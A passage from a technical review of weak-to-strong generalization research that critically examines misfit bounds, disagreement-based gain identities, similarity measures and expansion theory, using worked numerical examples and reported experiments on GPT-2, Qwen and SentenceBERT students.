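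Their next step isolates the cause better. They measured the losses of supervisor and student again, this time against the predictions of the best strong model, trained on true labels, instead of against the labels themselves. The student can represent this new target by construction. The misfit then tracked the gain much more closely, as it had in their synthetic experiments. This supports their diagnosis that realizability was the main problem, because changing the target should not have helped so much if poor optimization had caused most of the original gap.

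When error is measured against the best strong model, a gain also means only that the student is closer than its supervisor to that model, not necessarily to the truth. The student that could only learn a constant is an example. When the true values are 0 and 2, the best constant is 1. Measured against that constant, the supervisor's error is 0.58 and the student's is 0.09, so the gain matches the misfit exactly. An experimenter who saw only this comparison would report a perfect confirmation, even though the student's error against the truth is 0.91 higher than the supervisor's.

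For a very capable student, the two targets may nearly coincide, and the substitution would then be harmless. But measuring how close they are requires training a strong model on true labels and scoring it on true labels. For frozen GPT-2 features on these four tasks, the targets were too far apart for the misfit to give the size of the gain.

### What misfit implies without realizability

Misfit measures how far the student has moved from its supervisor. Only the additional assumptions make this a movement towards the truth. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove the same inequality for reversed KL independently and also give an exact formula for the gain that requires neither convexity nor realizability. For items with a definite true class, the formula reduces to

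gain in cross-entropy = average of log(student's probability for the true class / supervisor's probability for the true class)

Suppose the supervisor gives the true class a probability of 0.6. A student that raises it to 0.8 has a loss 0.29 lower than the supervisor's on that item, with a misfit of 0.09. A student that lowers it to 0.4 has a loss 0.41 higher, with a misfit of 0.08. The misfits are nearly the same, although the first student has improved on its supervisor and the second has introduced an error.

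*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by many of the same researchers, proves that the misfit does limit how far the student's loss can be from its supervisor's, in either direction. The difference is at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. A student with almost no misfit therefore can't be much better or much worse than its supervisor. A student with a large misfit may be much better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

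They tested this theory on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, training them to predict which of two responses people judged less harmful. More capable supervisors generally produced more accurate students. This agrees with the theorem, but we would expect better labels to help under almost any account of learning from labels. A sharper test would have estimated the constant and checked whether the difference in loss ever exceeded the limit.

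### A formula for the shortfall

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drop the convexity and realizability assumptions and write out the error term. They do this by averaging over many possible runs of the experiment, whereas the earlier theorems describe a single supervisor and student.

Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times, with a new sample of training data for the supervisor each time. Collect all the runs that ended with the same student, and average the predictions of their supervisors. Xu and colleagues call this average the posterior mean teacher. For squared loss, their inequality is

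average student error ≤ average supervisor error − average misfit + R

R = 2 × √(average student error) × √(average squared distance from student to posterior mean teacher)

If the student's predictions equal those of the posterior mean teacher, R is zero and the average gain is exactly the average misfit. For example, suppose the true value is 1, the supervisor predicts 0.6 in half of the runs and 1.2 in the other half, and the student always predicts their mean, 0.9. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.01, so the gain and the average misfit are both 0.09. The student removes the variation between supervisors but still differs from the true value by 0.1, as their mean does. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the student being able to predict the true value.

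The gain equals the misfit only on average. In the runs where the supervisor predicts 1.2, the gain is 0.03 and the misfit is 0.09. A single experiment with one supervisor could therefore show a gain smaller than the misfit even if the theory were exactly right.

Dropping the realizability condition does not solve the problem, because R includes the student's own error against the truth. In the example with constants, there is only one possible supervisor, so it is also the posterior mean teacher. When the true values are 0 and 2, R is 1.46 and the limit on the student's error is 1.15. The student's error of 1.09 is within that limit, but the supervisor's error was only 0.18, so the inequality holds but guarantees no gain. When the true values are 1 and 1, the limit is 0.51 and the student's error is 0.09. The inequality then guarantees a gain of only 0.07, while the original theorem gives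 the full 0.49.

R also depends on the distribution of supervisors that could have led to a given student, which one training run cannot reveal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior mean teacher is generally not computable in practice, so they prove that a student approaches it in one simple case. The supervisor is a linear function with random weights, and the student is a much wider model that trains only its last layer. There are fewer weak labels, n, than input dimensions, d. As the models and the data grow in proportion and the student becomes far wider than the supervisor, R goes to zero and the misfit approaches

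B(1 − n/d)

where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's weights. With a quarter as many labels as dimensions, the average gain is then three quarters of B.

This case differs greatly from the GPT-2 experiments. The proof keeps the overall size of the supervisor's average weights fixed while the total random variation grows with the number of dimensions, so almost all of the supervisor is noise that differs from run to run. Widening the student in this model also reduces the misfit towards its limit, whereas the misfit of the GPT-2 students increased with their size.

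### Averaging real supervisors

Xu and colleagues then ran experiments in which they fine-tuned all of the language models' weights, unlike in the earlier tests of the misfit theorems. GPT-2 supervised its three larger versions, and Qwen-1.8B supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For Amazon reviews, they trained supervisors on five separate samples of data and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. They also ran tests on the sentiment of Twitter posts.

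To approximate the posterior mean teacher, they averaged the log probabilities of several supervisors and trained students on the result. On the Amazon reviews, these students had consistently lower test losses than students with a single supervisor. This agrees with the theory, but averaging several models is a well-known way to improve predictions, so the students may simply have benefited from better labels. The average also included all the supervisors, whereas the theorem refers only to those that could have produced the student in question.

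Larger students generally had lower losses, and the advantage of using several supervisors shrank as the students grew. Xu and colleagues interpret this as larger students coming closer to the posterior mean teacher. On Amazon reviews, however, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student had a higher loss than the 7-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues suggest that an overly capable student may reduce the misfit too far and lose some of the gain. Testing that explanation would require measuring both students' misfit, but the experiments measured only the loss, its bias and its variance.

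Bias is the part of the loss that remains after averaging a model's predictions over many runs, and variance is the part due to differences between runs. In these experiments the bias was much larger than the variance, and a fall in bias accounted for most of the improvement as the students grew. In the theory's ideal case, a student always equals its posterior mean teacher, so the two have the same average prediction over all runs and therefore the same bias. The student's entire gain then comes from lower variance. Students of different sizes that learn from the same supervisors but differ in bias cannot all be in this ideal case. The largest might still be approaching it if their bias levelled off at the supervisor's, but a student whose bias fell below its supervisor's would owe part of its gain to something other than lower variance.

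## Can disagreement predict the gain in accuracy?

Misfit concerns loss and is a poor guide to how many of the supervisor's answers a student changes. For example, a student that moves every prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 changes every answer, but its misfit is only 0.0008. The natural counterpart for accuracy is disagreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor predict different classes. Like misfit, it can be measured without true labels.

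### Corrected and spoiled answers

On a two-class task, a disagreement always means that one model is right and the other is wrong, because two models that are both wrong have chosen the same class. Let a be the share of items that the student corrects and b the share that it spoils. Then

disagreement = a + b

gain in accuracy = a − b

In the running example, the supervisor scores 70% and the student 76%. If they disagree on 16% of the items, the student must have corrected 11% and spoiled 5%. With those two numbers swapped, the disagreement is still 16%, but the student scores 64% and the gain is −6 points. Disagreement therefore only limits the size of the gain, here to 16 points in either direction. If q is the share of disputed items on which the student is right, then

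gain = disagreement × (2q − 1)

In the example q is 11/16, or about 0.69, and the gain is positive whenever q is above one half.

The largest possible gain rises with disagreement until disagreement reaches the supervisor's error rate, then falls, because the student cannot correct more errors than the supervisor makes. If a student disagrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 40% of the items, it can correct at most 30% and must get wrong at least 10% that the supervisor got right, so it can gain at most 20 points. At 60% disagreement, it can't gain anything.

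With more than two classes, the models can also disagree when both are wrong. In chess, for example, they may choose two different wrong moves, which adds to the disagreement without affecting the gain.

### How often do students repeat their supervisors' errors?

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, which is 1 minus disagreement. After ordinary training, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement above that level means the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. In the running example, the supervisor makes 30 errors per hundred items and the student repeats 19 of them, with agreement at 84%.

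The student can make the same error as the weak model without having learned it from the weak model's labels. Some questions are hard enough that the student would have got them wrong even after training on true labels, and for others the dataset's own labels may be wrong.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on the items that the supervisors got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit the weak labels, and these students were trained without early stopping. They suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's errors when fine-tuning data is limited.

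Larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's errors, which counts against the idea that extra capacity automatically leads to more copying. But this trend does not explain the gain in accuracy. On a two-class task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so repeating fewer errors is the same as being more accurate where the supervisor is wrong.

The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In terms of the identity, it increased a with much less effect on b, which is what a method has to do to increase the gain. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. Writing w for the supervisor's accuracy, this means that 1 − a − b is less than w + a − b, or

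a > (1 − w)/2

These students had corrected more than half of their supervisors' errors.

### Similarity before training

Disagreement measured after training is known too late to help choose a supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before weak-to-strong training predicts how much the student will improve. The hypothesis is that models with different knowledge can learn more from each other.

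Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For each item, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same class, and add up the products. The average over items, A, is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. For two classes, independent models would reach

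C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct class. The similarity is

(A − C) / (1 − C)

The similarity is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often. Suppose two models always predict with full certainty and agree on 88% of the items. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would agree on 82%, so the similarity is 0.33. If each is right only 60% of the time, independent models would agree on 52%, so the similarity is 0.75.

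Because the measure uses probabilities, unconfident models look dissimilar. Two identical models that are right on 80% of the items, and always give their chosen class a probability of 0.6, have a similarity of only 0.03. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because a version of the measure based only on the chosen classes showed the same trend. The measure can be computed before the student is trained, but it requires true labels, because p₁ and p₂ in the chance correction depend on the correct class.

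Across the 180 training runs, 12 for each of the 15 tasks, similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement, so students improved more on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less. The correlation was −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for 72% of the variation in improvement on its own, but only 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained.

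### Improvement over what?

For these correlations, Goel and colleagues measured improvement relative to the student's initial accuracy, not the supervisor's accuracy. They obtained the initial accuracy by training a new classification head on the student.

| | Average accuracy | Points above the student's start |
|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | 0 |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
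| Student after training | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 |

Of the student's 7.4-point improvement, 4.1 points only bring it level with its supervisor, which a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also gain. The remaining 3.3 points are a − b, the gain used to calculate the PGR of 0.46.

This choice of starting point could produce much of the correlation. A student that cannot yet do a task is close to guessing, so its answers often differ from any supervisor's, and it can also improve the most from almost any training. Controlling for the accuracy difference removes part of this effect, and the correlation shrank a lot with that control.

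Similarity also varied mostly between tasks and little between model pairs on the same task. The 180 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations, and chance alone would often produce a partial correlation of −0.35 in a sample that small. Because similarity varied so little within each task, the result is also of little help in choosing between supervisors for a given task.

Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker supervisors from the analysis because their students got worse on some tasks. There, the supervisor was less accurate than the untrained student. Those cases would have been a good test of the hypothesis, because a bad supervisor can differ greatly from its student without having anything useful to teach it.

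*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves that students gain more when their representations differ from their supervisors', but that the gain can still disappear when the proportions of groups in the data shift.

### Elicited and transferred knowledge

A student could come to answer a question correctly in two ways. Burns and colleagues propose elicitation, in which training brings out knowledge the student already had. Goel and colleagues add that the student may also learn new things from the supervisor, which they call complementary knowledge transfer.

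To separate the two, they trained another copy of the strong model on the true labels the supervisor had learned from. They then sorted the test items by whether this reference model and the supervisor were right, and measured the weak-to-strong student's accuracy on each group. The shares of test items in the table are estimates from the models' average accuracies. The last column covers the items the student trained on.

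| Which model is right | Share of test items | Student's accuracy, test items | Student's accuracy, training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | about 76% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the strong reference model | about 10% | 72% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | about 3% | 42% | 59% |
| Neither | about 11% | 12% | 9% |

When only the reference model is right, the student cannot have got the correct answer from its supervisor, so Goel and colleagues attribute the student's 72% accuracy to elicitation. When only the supervisor is right, they attribute the student's 42% accuracy to transfer. On new items, the student thus behaves more like the strong reference model than like its supervisor. Even on training items that the supervisor labeled wrongly and the reference model got right, the student answered correctly 56% of the time. All these runs used the confidence loss, which makes it easier for the student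 to resist wrong labels.

The distinction between a and b changes what these figures imply. A student can correct an answer only where its supervisor is wrong. Multiplying shares by accuracies suggests that the student corrected about 8.5% of the test items, 7 points of which came from items that the reference model also answered correctly. Where only the supervisor is right, the student can at best match it. Transferred knowledge can therefore reduce b, but it can never add to a. It helps to explain why the student improves on its own starting point, while the corrections that put it ahead of its supervisor must come from elsewhere. (These estimates imply a gain of nearly 5 points instead of the measured 3.3, presumably because the group averages give every task equal weight, however few items it contributes to a group.)

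It is also unclear how much of the 42% is transfer. Fine-tuning the models on a different random half of the true labels changed 10–11% of their predictions. Goel and colleagues use this to explain the student's 12% accuracy where both the supervisor and the reference model are wrong. But items on which those two models disagree are probably closer to the borderline than most, so more than 11% of the predictions there may change by chance. Scoring a second reference model, trained on the other half of the data, on the same group of items would show how many predictions change.

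The same problem affects their claim that the true ceiling is higher than people have assumed. At least one of the two models, the supervisor or the reference model, is right on 89.2% of the test items, compared with 86.3% for the reference model alone. If two training runs of the reference model each scored 86.3% and differed on 10% of the items, at least one of them would be right on 91.3%. By this measure, a second run of the same model would add more "complementary knowledge" than the weak supervisor does. Reaching an accuracy of 89.2% or 91.3% would also require knowing which model is right on every item where the two differ.

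### What each predictor requires

A predictor is most useful if it is available before training and needs no true labels.

| Predictor | Available before the student trains? | Needs true labels? | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | Yes | Yes | Roughly how accurate the student will be |
| Chance-corrected similarity | Yes | Yes, for the chance correction | Which tasks bring large improvements over the student's start |
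| Comparison of representations | Yes | No | The student's final error under different supervisors |
| Misfit | No | No | The gain in loss, if the theorem's assumptions hold |
| Disagreement | No | No | The largest possible gain or loss of accuracy |
| Disagreement and q | No | Yes, on disputed items | The gain in accuracy, exactly |

Even a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its value to the student. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

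The comparison of representations comes from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested it on one fully fine-tuned student with 28 smaller language models as supervisors. The comparison correlated strongly with the student's final error, but this doesn't show that it predicts the gain in accuracy, because better supervisors tend to produce better students even when the students only imitate them.

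Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that misfit need not be related to accuracy. In their experiments, larger GPT-2 students had more misfit, and accuracy never fell as student size increased on three of the four text datasets. But each dataset had only three students, and ranking them by size gives the same order as ranking them by misfit.

### Predicting results for new models

A correlation describes completed runs. To show that a measure predicts the gain, researchers would have to fit the relationship on some runs and use it to forecast the gain in others. Goel and colleagues calculated their correlations over the same 180 runs and held none back for testing.

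A test that held out only model pairs would be too easy. Similarity and improvement both depended heavily on the task, so a forecast could do well on a new pair just by using how much other pairs had improved on the same task. Predicting improvement on new tasks would be harder, as would ranking several supervisors on one task. The forecast should also be more accurate than one based only on the accuracies of the supervisor and the untrained student.

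Researchers have run tests of this kind in ordinary distillation, where a student learns from text written by a teacher that is usually stronger. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) scores each candidate teacher by the gradients its text produces in the student, which are the direction and size of the weight changes that training on the text would cause. This score correlated more strongly with the student's final accuracy than the teacher's own performance did. Choosing teachers by the score instead of by performance improved students' results by 7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 2% on the harder MATH dataset.

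*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) chose a teacher before training, using only 200 sample solutions from each candidate. On average, the chosen teachers were nearly as good as the best one available.

Both results show that comparing the teacher and student can be more informative than looking at the teacher's score alone. But they concern the student's final performance, not whether it will beat its teacher.

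### Finding out who is right

If disagreement is known, predicting the gain requires only q, the share of disputed items on which the student is right. Two methods for selecting training data estimate something close to q. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network on the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each weak label is correct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier was trained only on ARC, a set of science questions, but worked to some degree on other subjects, including reading comprehension and mathematics.

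When the two models disagree on a two-class item, exactly one is right, so a reliable estimate of either model's accuracy on these items would be enough to predict the gain. If t is the estimated probability that the weak label is correct, each disputed item adds 1 − 2t to the expected net gain in correct answers. In the running example, the supervisor is right on 5 of every 16 disputed items, so an average t of 0.31 gives the correct forecast of a 6-point gain.

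However, an estimate that is accurate on average can be badly wrong on disputed items. The supervisor in the example is right 70% of the time, so a predictor that gave every label a t of 0.7 would be correct on average, but it would forecast a loss of 6.4 points. The strong student's disagreement is evidence against a label, and the predictor has to account for it. Neither method was designed to forecast the gain, so their success at selecting data does not show that they could.

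True labels solve the problem more directly, and only the items on which the models disagree need them. When q is 11/16, about 25 labelled disagreements are enough to put the estimate of q two standard errors above one half. Labelling items at random would take about 155 labels to find that many disagreements, because the models agree on most items, and labels for those items provide no information about the gain.

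Halving the distance between q and one half takes about four times as many labels. Li and Cai prove a similar inverse-square rule for linear students and squared loss. In their simulations, which chose the labelled items at random, determining the sign of every gain with a 10% chance of any mistake took 175 labels for two independent comparisons and 749 labels for 256 comparisons.

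## Does text data have the expansion that error correction needs?

Disagreement alone cannot predict the gain, because it counts the supervisor's errors that the student corrects together with the right answers that the student gets wrong. The expansion theory of Lang and colleagues separates the two without requiring knowledge of which model is right on each item. If the data has enough structure and the student's predictions follow it, the student must correct at least a certain share of the supervisor's errors. Unlike the misfit theorems, the theory is about error rates, so it predicts accuracy directly. Lang and colleagues also tried to measure expansion on real text.

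### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

A neighbourhood N(x) is a set of inputs similar to x, such as its paraphrases. The theory works with any symmetric choice of neighbourhoods, meaning that if one text is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

A classifier is η-robust at x if it labels at most a fraction η of x's neighbours differently from x. If η is 0, a single paraphrase with a different label makes the classifier non-robust at x.

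Expansion is a property of the data. For two sets of inputs A and B, the data has (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

The left side is the share of A that has a neighbour in U, and P(U | B) is the share of B that U makes up. If c is 0.8, any half of B has neighbours in more than 40% of A. (Here q is a minimum size, not the share of disputed items on which the student is right.)

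For error correction, B contains the examples of one class that the supervisor labelled correctly, and A contains the examples of the same class that it labelled wrongly. The theorem requires expansion only for subsets of B that consist of all the examples in B that some possible student classifies both correctly and robustly.

### How expansion forces corrections

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 negative reviews and wrongly calls 10 of them positive. A student agrees with 88 of the 90 correct labels, or 98%, and gives each of those 88 reviews the same label as all its paraphrases. If c is 0.8, more than 78% of the 10 wrongly labelled reviews, so at least eight, are paraphrases of those 88. The student must therefore call those eight negative too. It corrects at least eight errors and introduces two, so it makes at most four errors, compared with the supervisor's ten.

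A student that copied all ten errors would have to give some pairs of paraphrases different labels. It could be fully robust on at most a fraction q of the correctly labelled reviews. Any larger robust set would have neighbours among the wrongly labelled reviews, and the student would have to label those neighbours correctly.

The theorem of Lang and colleagues turns this into a limit on the student's error. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on one class, d the disagreement between student and supervisor on that class, and ρ the share of examples at which the student is not robust. Then

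student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

The theorem requires α below one half and q below ¾(1 − 2α). The student may disagree with its supervisor or be non-robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples.

Any student's error is at most d + α, because each of its errors either repeats one of the supervisor's or is a disagreement with the supervisor. Expansion lowers this limit by 1.5cα. If ρ is zero, the theorem guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor whenever d is less than 1.5cα. In the example, d is 0.10 and the limit is 0.08.

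A tighter version of the theorem follows the reasoning more closely. On a two-class task, the student's error is α + d − 2a, where a is the share of all items that the student corrects. Expansion supplies a minimum for a, and with ρ = 0 the result is

student's error ≤ (d − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

In the example, this limit is 0.044, close to the four errors in a hundred.

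A second theorem covers examples that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. A student that treats neighbours alike will disagree with the weak labels on such an example's correctly labelled neighbours if it is wrong on the example, and on the wrongly labelled neighbours if it is right. Wrong answers usually cause more disagreement because most weak labels are correct. If the student also fits the weak labels well, it can therefore be wrong on only a limited share of the unlabelled examples, as long as these have enough neighbours of both kinds.

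### A measurement on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested these ideas on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The supervisor was the earlier rule, which labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often and gives no label if the counts are equal. It labelled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network for comparing texts.

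To estimate expansion, they needed a correctly labelled neighbour for each wrongly labelled review. First, a paraphrase model that could not output either of the rule's two words reworded the review. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the word that triggers the correct label. For example, "an incredible burden" in a negative review could become "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on true labels to discard rewrites whose sentiment appeared to have changed, but this classifier mislabelled 10.6% of the test reviews.

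Leaving robustness aside, the estimate of c for one student is a ratio of two accuracies:

c ≈ (student's accuracy on the rewrites) / (student's accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews)

The theorem requires the lowest c that any possible student would produce. To approximate it, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and kept the lowest value. The disagreement and the student's error in the table are also the worst of the five runs. The simple limit is calculated from the other columns, with ρ = 0.

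| Labelled reviews | Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Simple limit | Tighter limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Both limits are below the supervisor's error on negative reviews, where the student improved on its supervisor, and above it on positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish cases where the student corrects its supervisor from cases where it does not.

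If the disagreement and the error come from the same run, the student corrected about 9.5 of every 100 negative reviews and spoiled 2.5. Of every 100 positive reviews, it corrected 13.5 and spoiled 15.5. It changed many more answers on the positive reviews, but slightly more than half of those changes were wrong.

The contrast is weaker in the averages. On positive reviews, the student's accuracy over the five runs averaged 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 67.1% for the supervisor. The lack of correction in the table therefore describes the worst run, not the typical one. When the limit is above the supervisor's error, the theorem can't guarantee correction, but correction may still occur.

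The average error on negative reviews was 4.5%, so the worst run's error cannot have been 4%. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error of about 5%, which is at the tighter limit.

The second table covers the 94% of reviews that the rule left unlabelled.

| Unlabelled reviews | Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews | Limit on error | Student's error |
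|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.50, so both limits are informative. However, the limit for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes in the measured value of 0.16. It would be about 0.47 if that value were 0.15, and about 0.28 if it were 0.17.

### The missing measurement of robustness

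The theory depends on both expansion in the data and robustness in the student. Lang and colleagues ignored the robustness terms when they calculated the limits because they aimed to show that expansion exists. Setting ρ to zero in the tighter formula reproduces their values of 0.05 and 0.37.

This omission may not matter much for labelled negative reviews, because the student could be non-robust on about a quarter of them before the tighter limit rose to the supervisor's error. For unlabelled negative reviews, each percentage point of non-robust examples adds about four points to the limit, so 3% would bring it close to the error of random guessing.

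A measurement of expansion means little without a measurement of robustness, as the classifier that uses only which words occur shows. It was exactly as accurate as the rule on labelled reviews but classified every unlabelled review as negative. Its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student.

If this classifier copies the rule, it gets every correctly labelled review right. It also gets every rewrite right, because each one contains the word that triggers the correct label. The estimate of c is then 1, higher than for the SentenceBERT student, even though the classifier corrects nothing. With c = 1, d = 0 and ρ = 0, the tighter limit on negative reviews is about −0.14, which is impossible for an error rate. Setting ρ to zero is wrong here, because the classifier changes its answer whenever "incredible" becomes "horrible".

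Some indirect evidence suggests that the SentenceBERT student was more consistent. With ρ = 0, the tighter limit is the error a student would have if it were as accurate on the wrongly labelled reviews as on their rewrites. The student's actual errors were within two percentage points of that limit. But this compares averages, and robustness concerns individual pairs. A direct test would count how often the student gives a review and its rewrite different labels.

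### Does copying an error cost more than it saves?

The intuitive argument for expansion goes from a copied error to its correctly labelled neighbours. An older theorem about self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, uses expansion in the same direction. Lang and colleagues adapted this theorem for comparison.

Suppose a student copies a fraction u of the supervisor's errors. This avoids disagreement on αu of the examples. If it treats neighbours alike, it also gets at least (1 − α)cu of the examples wrong that the supervisor labelled correctly. Copying therefore costs more than it saves if

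c > α / (1 − α)

The measured c in this direction was 0.17 on negative reviews, above the threshold of 0.12, and 0.32 on positive reviews, below the threshold of 0.49. So copying should have been a bad strategy only on the negative reviews, which is where the student clearly beat its supervisor.

Lang and colleagues present the result for positive reviews as a limitation of the older theorem, because its conditions fail there while their theorem still applies. But their theorem did not guarantee an improvement on those reviews either.

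### How reliable is a check of expansion?

The estimate of c could be wrong in either direction. The five trained classifiers may not include the one whose correct answers expand least, which would make the estimate too high. Generating only one rewrite per review can miss other neighbours, which makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error was larger.

Checking every subset exactly is impractical. A hundred examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. The problem is also coNP-complete, so a badly expanding subset is easy to verify once found, but a polynomial-time method for deciding whether one exists is possible only if P = NP. Lang and colleagues leave open whether it is easier to check only the subsets that a student could produce.

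They prove that an estimate from a finite sample will be close to the true value if the sample is large enough. The possible overestimate is roughly proportional to √(V/n), where n is the number of wrongly labelled examples and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the student is. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 numbers has a VC dimension of 769. The test set contained only about 100 wrongly labelled negative reviews and 160 wrongly labelled positive ones, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Even if we ignore constants, guaranteeing an overestimate of at most 0.1 would take about 77,000 wrongly labelled reviews.

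The theorem requires this many reviews because it covers every linear classifier at once. A hundred reviews give a reasonable estimate for one fixed classifier, and most of the uncertainty is about classifiers that nobody trained.

The check also needs true labels, to separate correctly labelled reviews from wrongly labelled ones and to filter the rewrites. It is therefore useful for explaining a gain, but not for predicting one when true labels are unavailable.

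### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes a more specific explanation of where useful neighbours come from. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. For example, a review might call a film "horrible" and also complain that the plot goes nowhere. The word rule labels this review correctly because it contains "horrible". The student can learn from it that complaints about the plot are negative, and can then classify reviews that contain only such complaints.

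In this account, the supervisor's labels are reliable on examples with an easy pattern and unreliable on those with only a hard one. The student learns the hard pattern from the overlap examples, which contain both. Shin and colleagues apply the expansion framework to this case by assuming that correctly labelled overlap examples have neighbours among the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. Their limit on the student's error depends on c but not on the share of overlap examples. That share still matters because it determines how many reliably labelled examples of the hard pattern the student trains on.

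Their method for finding overlap examples needs no true labels:

1. Sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence, find a point where the scores change abruptly, and classify everything below it as hard-only.
2. For each remaining example, compute its highest similarity to any hard-only example, using the model's internal activations. Find another abrupt change in these scores and classify everything above it as overlap.

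The researchers chose cosine similarity for the second step after trying several alternatives.

They tested the idea on 19 datasets with the same two models as EleutherAI, training only linear probes. The method classified 13% of the examples as overlap on PAWS, where the task is to recognize paraphrases, and 77% on Amazon reviews, with the other datasets in between. For each dataset, they then trained students on sets of a fixed size, varying the share of overlap examples from 0 to 100%.

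Students generally became more accurate as this share rose. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes. With too few overlap examples or a very noisy detector, the student does worse than its supervisor. With more overlap examples, it roughly matches or slightly beats the supervisor, and with enough reliably detected ones, it approaches the strong ceiling. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a failure on any dataset can be attributed to too little overlap or poor detection.

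The experiment also changed the quality of the labels. On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, the supervisor had low confidence on about 90% of the non-overlap examples. Raising the overlap share from 0 to 100% therefore replaced mostly low-confidence labels with higher-confidence ones. If the confident labels were more accurate, as the theory assumes, students would have improved even without learning any hard pattern from the overlap examples.

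A fairer comparison would replace overlap examples with easy-only examples whose labels are equally accurate. Shin and colleagues did compare the types separately on synthetic data, where they controlled which patterns each example contained. Adding overlap examples mainly improved accuracy on hard-only test examples, while adding easy-only or hard-only examples did not produce weak-to-strong gains. This supports the mechanism, but in data constructed to contain it. On the language datasets, they varied the share of examples detected as overlap but did not measure the expansion constant c.

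### Expansion with language models as supervisors

There appears to be no published estimate of c for a language model supervisor. The closest later work is *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), which trained a four-billion-parameter model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning about how reducing the activity of one gene affects another. The weak labels came from a majority vote among several language model judgements and attempts to complete the reasoning from each step. One of the supervisors was larger than the student, at 32 billion parameters, so this was not a standard weak-to-strong experiment.

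Chan and colleagues found the 20 nearest neighbours of each reasoning step and measured how much the supervisors agreed on those neighbours. Training on only the labels for which the supervisors agreed on both the step and its neighbours, about 62% of the total, gave nearly the same result as training on all the labels. Performance on a cell type absent from the training data improved further when they added steps on which the supervisors disagreed but whose neighbours had high agreement.

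They consider these results consistent with expansion, which their theorem assumes. But supervisors can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between them is not the same as expansion. Measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the steps had no expert-verified labels. Their experiments tested a way to select data, which could work simply because the selected labels are more accurate.

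The film review result may not carry over to language model supervisors. The word rule's errors depend on a single word, so a small edit turns a wrong label into a correct one. A small language model that doesn't know a scientific fact might give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of the question. Its errors would then have no correctly labelled paraphrases as neighbours, so expansion would require a broader definition of neighbour, such as different questions about the same fact. But the broader the definition, the less reason there is to expect that the student will give all the neighbours the same label, or that the label will be correct.

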